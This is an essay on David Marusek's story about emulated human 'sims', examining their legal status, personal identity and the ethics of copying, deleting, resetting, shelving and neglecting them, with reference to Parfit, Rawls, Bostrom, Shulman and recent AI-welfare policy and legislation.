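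*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argues that an artificial mind could come to deserve moral consideration through consciousness or through agency, the ability to pursue its own goals based on its own beliefs and desires. The paper treats the argument from agency as more controversial, because many philosophers think that a being without consciousness cannot have moral status. Some philosophers also require experiences that feel good or bad. Anne is conscious and has many bad experiences, so she qualifies on either view. The Chattel Conventions instead require imagination, which is close to agency because agents use it to weigh what they might do. They give no weight to consciousness, even when the examiner has called it beautiful. Under these rules the doxie, who looked forward to hurting Anne, becomes a citizen, while Anne goes back on Ben's inventory.

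American states that have legislated on the status of real AI systems have done so without setting a test. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 barred legal personhood for artificial intelligence, in the same provisions that bar it for animals and inanimate objects. A Kentucky legislator is proposing a similar law, which would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). Ohio's House Bill 469 would declare AI systems nonsentient and forbid them to marry, but it looks unlikely to pass. Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, expected the state to pass no AI regulation before its lawmakers' December deadline.

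Anthropic has gone a little further than the law. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) introduced a rule against abusive behaviour toward its Claude models, in force since November 12. The rule covers only sustained and needless cruelty, and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research (Goa, *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, 2026). The policy does not explicitly mention "model welfare", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour against its Claude AI* (2026). Goa reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, and Pope Leo XIV have both publicly rejected the idea that AI could be conscious. If they are right, the rule protects nobody, which is what Ben thinks about Manumission Day.

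### Citizens and wards

There is a reasonable case for the test. A citizen of Simopolis holds stock, makes agreements and looks after herself, and people who cannot imagine how things might turn out are easy to cheat. The question about the vows fairly tests an ability citizens need, since anyone who signs a contract should know what she will do if the other party breaks it. The medallions are a reason to have some kind of test, because one of them became hundreds in an afternoon and each would presumably have been due its ten shares.

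All this might justify keeping Anne out of Simopolis, but it does not justify giving her to Ben. When a living adult cannot manage her affairs, a court can appoint a guardian, who has to act in her interests and answer to the court, while an owner has no such duty. The government in the story already has a board of law that decides when anyone may store, reset or delete a sim that passed, and it could have had the board protect the sims that failed too.

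The law treats the living Anne differently from her sim. In Cathy's account of the living Anne's last days, Ben went to court to stop his wife's assisted suicide, arguing that her illness had made her incompetent, but the court left the decision to her. If Ben had won, he might have prevented her death, but he would not have owned her. He does own the sim Anne, who has the same illness and, by the messenger's own reading, an accurate copy of the living Anne's nervous system.

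## What is owed to a copy of a person?

The living Anne has thought harder than any other owner in the story about what she owes her sims. She asks each new sim whether to keep or delete her, and she has promised never to reset any of them, partly because she might wake up as a sim herself. But she might still delete one, in Marusek's words, "for whatever reason".

### One in thirty-seven

Suppose the album holds 36 sims of Anne. Then 37 women remember growing up as Anne, and 36 of them are recordings. Each of the 36 remembers posing and expecting to get on with her day afterwards, but only the living Anne got to.

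The living Anne remembers walking away from all 36 castings, but this gives her no reason to expect to walk away from the next one, because only the woman who walked away every time could have that record. Her chances are hard to state. Before the first casting, Anne could count everyone who will one day remember being her. That makes 37 women, only one of them living, so her chance of being the living one is a little under 3 percent. Or she could treat each casting as a coin toss between the woman who leaves and the copy who stays. She would then have to win 36 times in a row, at odds of about one in 69 billion. Most people would ignore both calculations and say she was certain to be the living Anne, because the same body sits down and gets up.

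In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines surgeons dividing one man's brain and putting each half into a new body, a case philosophers call fission. Two people wake up, both with the man's memories and character. They cannot both be him, since they are different people, and neither has a better claim than the other. According to deRosset's lecture notes (2023), Parfit holds that nobody can say which of them is the original because the question has no answer. He thinks it does not need one. As Uzquiano explains in *What Matters in Survival*, Parfit thinks we should care about psychological continuity and connectedness, the links of memory, intention and character that normally tie a person to her own future. A man who divides has those links to two people instead of one.

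Unlike fission, a casting leaves the original body intact, so most people would call the living Anne the real one. Parfit does not think the body matters much. In another of his cases, a scanner creates a replica of him on Mars and leaves him on Earth with a failing heart. He argues that dying on Earth while the replica lives on would be about as good as ordinary survival. If he is right, Anne, as she waits for the timer, has as much reason to care about the sim as about her own future in her original body.

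Before the timer clicks, the promise never to reset is in Anne's own interest. Afterwards it is much less so, because the living Anne can let go of her bouquet and so knows she is not a sim. She will never turn into the twelve-year-old in her album, and the sims cannot punish her for breaking her word. Her remaining selfish reason concerns the next casting, when the new sim will depend on Anne, who controls the chip. Her best protection is to be a woman who keeps this promise. The wedding sim relies on this at the fourth anniversary when she protests that she has never reset a sim. "Well, I kinda do now, sister," says the living Anne, whom illness and marriage have changed.

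In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) argues that protecting emulated minds is a matter for institutions more than for individual ethics. The two promises in the story support that view, because Anne broke hers when she became ill and Ben broke his when museums started making offers.

Fairness gives Anne a steadier reason than self-interest does. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), asked what rules people would choose if they did not know which place in society they would occupy. Anne really is in that position until the timer clicks. She would want a rule against resetting, because every reset makes somebody discover again that she is a sim. She might well want a quick end for a sim in hopeless misery, but she would hardly let the living woman delete sims for whatever reason she liked, given that 36 of the 37 Annes are sims.

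The graduate in the album makes a similar point when she says that the sims belong to her as much as to the living Anne. Her claim does not require 36 sims to outvote one woman. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, suggest that people who duplicate themselves might have to share their voting power with the duplicates, since otherwise anyone could win an election by copying themselves. The 36 sims and the living Anne would then share one vote. That seems reasonable for elections, but a sim who faces deletion stands to lose her whole life, however many other Annes there are. An online reply, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate the idea that one digital mind might have a stronger claim than a human with the idea that a great many might have stronger claims in total. The graduate's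 claim depends on neither idea, because she only has to count for as much as one other person.

### Agreeing to be copied

Anne agreed to the casting, and her sim remembers agreeing. If Parfit is right about what matters, the sim has nearly as good a claim as the living woman to have made that decision. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, the Oxford philosopher Anders Sandberg asked whether a contract still applies to both copies after somebody duplicates one of the parties, and what happens to marriages. The sims in the story are sure they are married. The simographer recorded them after the wedding vows, and the sim Anne holds her husband to his vows about 450 years later.

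The sim's consent to the casting need not bind her as a vow would. A vow is a promise to somebody else, who can insist on it, whereas consent is permission to do something to oneself, and people can usually withdraw it. A volunteer may leave a medical experiment halfway through, for example. Geraldine tries to withdraw her consent every time she wakes, but her daughter won't let her.

The couple also agreed to have sims, which is not quite the same as agreeing to be sims. Benjamin has made sims before, yet his first reaction is that he never expected to be one. He agreed as an owner, and somebody else was going to live with the result. Anne at least had three dozen sims to tell her what it was like. But even she can forget whose consent matters. When she is about to delete the souvenir chip of the young Cathy, the graduate suggests that Cathy might want it back. Anne replies that Cathy gave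 it to her, so it is hers. Neither of them asks the sim of Cathy, who is sitting in front of them at a banquet table.

The keep-or-delete question gives a sim a say, but too early. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, think people should make digital minds that are likely to approve of having been created. They add that nobody should create a mind that is likely to be miserable, even one that would approve, because its maker could have engineered the approval. A wedding casting comes close to engineering approval, since the sim Anne answers in the mood the simographer asked for. Ben's upgrade later removes her happiness, and by the end she is begging for deletion. Nobody asks her again whether she wants to exist until Benjamin does, just before they try to delete themselves.

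A sim who gives the wrong answer at the reception gets no second chance, because the couple can pose again. The research organisation Carboncopies lists discarding imperfect brain emulations among the ethical problems of developing a good one. Sandberg told Live Science that early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations whom we would have a duty to look after, and that it might be wrong to switch them off. The Annes think immediate deletion is kinder when a sim will never recover, but they can hardly know that a few minutes after a casting. The wedding sim's case shows that a first impression can be a poor guide to how a sim will develop.

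### Deletion, resetting, shelving and neglect

Death is usually bad for several connected reasons, as Sandberg told Live Science. It may involve suffering, and it irreversibly ends experience and identity. A sim's owner can make it suffer, end its experience, or end its identity, each without the others.

Deletion hurts very little. When the sim Anne orders her own deletion, she feels only a tingling before Ben cancels the order. But deletion destroys the sim's whole future, and how bad that is depends partly on who else remains. Ben's office proxy is a few hours old when he deletes it. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to include many like this, mentally mature but very young, and they say that dying young might give such minds a strong claim to a longer life. They also say it is unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the old one. If the proxy is another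 instance of Ben, then Ben has lost only a day of phone calls. That is harder to say of the graduate. The living Anne has the graduate's memories but little of her hope or her temper, so deleting the graduate destroys something the living Anne no longer has. After the housecleaning and the suicide, deleting the wedding sim would leave no Anne.

Resetting resembles what Sandberg calls a "partial death", in which an emulation is destroyed and restored from a backup that lacks its latest memories. In Eric Schwitzgebel's *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, a character named Shriya dies after a parachute jump and is restored from a five-month-old backup. A friend tells her what she missed, and she has to retake a knitting course. Schwitzgebel compares this to losing progress in a video game. He thinks the loss would be greater if the backup were ten years old, and much more like death if it dated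 from when she was five.

By that measure, the museum's reset takes very little from the sim Anne, who has been switched on for perhaps a few days in four and a half centuries. But in that time she has learned how her marriage ended, judged her husband and decided to die, so the age of her backup is a poor guide to what the reset destroys. She does not feel the loss, but unlike Shriya, she did not knowingly take the risk and has no friend to fill her in. The reset also makes her go through her first disorientation again.

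Shelving lasts much longer, but the sim experiences none of it. Marusek describes it with a different comparison each time: the sim Anne's thoughts shatter like glass, scatter like pigeons or flit away like larks. Then she is somewhere else, and it is later. Her memories are intact, but she wakes to find that her best friend is ancient, that the original Anne has died, and that Bobby, the son she never met, is probably dead too. According to Gizmodo, Sandberg has asked whether an emulation might have a right to run in real time so that it can deal properly with people outside the computer. Such a right would have let the sim Anne know her son.

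Even so, shelving is usually better than deletion. Bostrom and Shulman recommend that developers store today's most advanced AI systems instead of erasing them, so that somebody can later revive them and improve their lives. They suggest a developer might reasonably spend about 0.1 percent of a system's running costs on this. But revival may not bring a better life. In the story, people in a more advanced age wake the sim Anne and want to put her in a museum.

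Neglect is the only one of the four that the sim Anne feels for as long as it lasts. Sims do not sleep, so after the examiner leaves, she lies awake on the sofa while "time simply passed". She does not hear the insults that the medallions shout. She would like to be shelved, or even reset. Neglect erases no data from the chip, so an owner might think he had done her no harm.

Ben naps for two hours, unaware that the sim Anne is suffering. After he nods off, and before the test, she talks to herself for what seems like days. She may be exaggerating, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that digital minds could run much faster than brains, and that time should be counted as the mind experiences it. An owner who forgot such a mind over dinner could leave it alone for what feels to it like a year. The decree on Manumission Day restricts storing, resetting and deleting a free sim, but the messenger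 mentions no rule against leaving one alone in a room.

### Whether a cure would leave her Anne

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes judging the treatment of an emulated animal by analogy with a real one. Applied to a human emulation, the same approach would treat the sim Anne as a patient with severe depression. In the story, the examiner finds missing enzymes and damaged synapses in her simulated nervous system, and says the early digital format has made matters worse. When she asks him to fix her, he answers that the only possible repair would replace so much code that she "wouldn't be Anne anymore".

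Nobody says that ordinary treatment for depression turns the patient into someone else. People who recover with drugs or therapy keep their names, their marriages and their debts, and many of them say they feel like themselves again. The living Anne went further and had surgeons alter the serotonin receptors in her brain. Cathy thought it was a nasty business, but neither she nor Ben thought the woman who came home was someone else. Everyone also still calls the sim Anne, though Ben rebuilt much of her when he upgraded her that same afternoon, giving her new hands and removing her permanent happiness.

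The examiner may mean that in a primitive recording, the code for her mood is so tangled with the rest of her code that he would have to rewrite most of her. Shulman and Bostrom accept that a radical enough change to a human mind could destroy personal identity. The sim Anne half agrees with the examiner, since on the sofa she thinks, "I am defective. I am worthless. I am Anne."

The other Benjamins' plan to patch Anne with pieces of Ben's later partners comes closer to replacing her. Parfit imagines a series of operations that replace more and more of his cells until the result is Greta Garbo. He would clearly survive the smallest replacement and not the complete one, but he denies that there must be an exact point in between where he stops existing. Anne might likewise stay much as she was if she received only a little of a later partner's cheerfulness, and might not if she received a great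 deal, but the examiner lets her answer only yes or no.

His advice to ask Ben to delete her weakens his position. Deletion would certainly leave nothing of Anne, while even a drastic repair might save her memory of the wedding and her love of old furniture. If he objects to the repair because too little of her would survive it, he should object to deletion more. He could also have let her choose, as doctors usually do with a patient who understands the risk. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting a saved earlier version of a mind watch the effects of a change and veto it, a safeguard only digital minds could use. But an unrepaired Anne who woke up to approve the result would still be ill, and the healthy Anne would be a separate person.

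### Two Benjamins

The sim Benjamin tries something like this. The other Bens put him through a "codon interlarding", which Marusek does not explain, and he returns as two men who speak in unison. One has the old doughy skin and fixed grin of the casting, while the other has a modern body and a face that can look frightened. He has not merged with the older Bens, and he says he could move into the new body with negligible loss of personality.

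Benjamin might be one mind with two bodies or two minds that still agree about everything. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) observe that it is much less plausible to speak of one person with two bodies once the halves have separated for good and formed their own memories. The Benjamins have not yet separated in this way. When Anne says that she failed the test, they point at each other and say "Delete you", and only the modern one vanishes. If they were one mind, he has given up a better body to stay with his wife. If they were two, one of them has died, but he agreed to it, and the survivor shares almost everything he was. The survivor also keeps the editing tool that the Bens installed, so he is not quite the groom as he was first cast.

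Anne cannot have the same treatment because, as she tells him, there are no modern Annes. Hundreds of Bens can help treat another Ben, but the living Anne deleted her album and died young. The older Annes were gloomy and their recordings were just as primitive, so they might not have cured her. But the graduate had offered to look after the others, and could at least have sat with Anne on the sofa.
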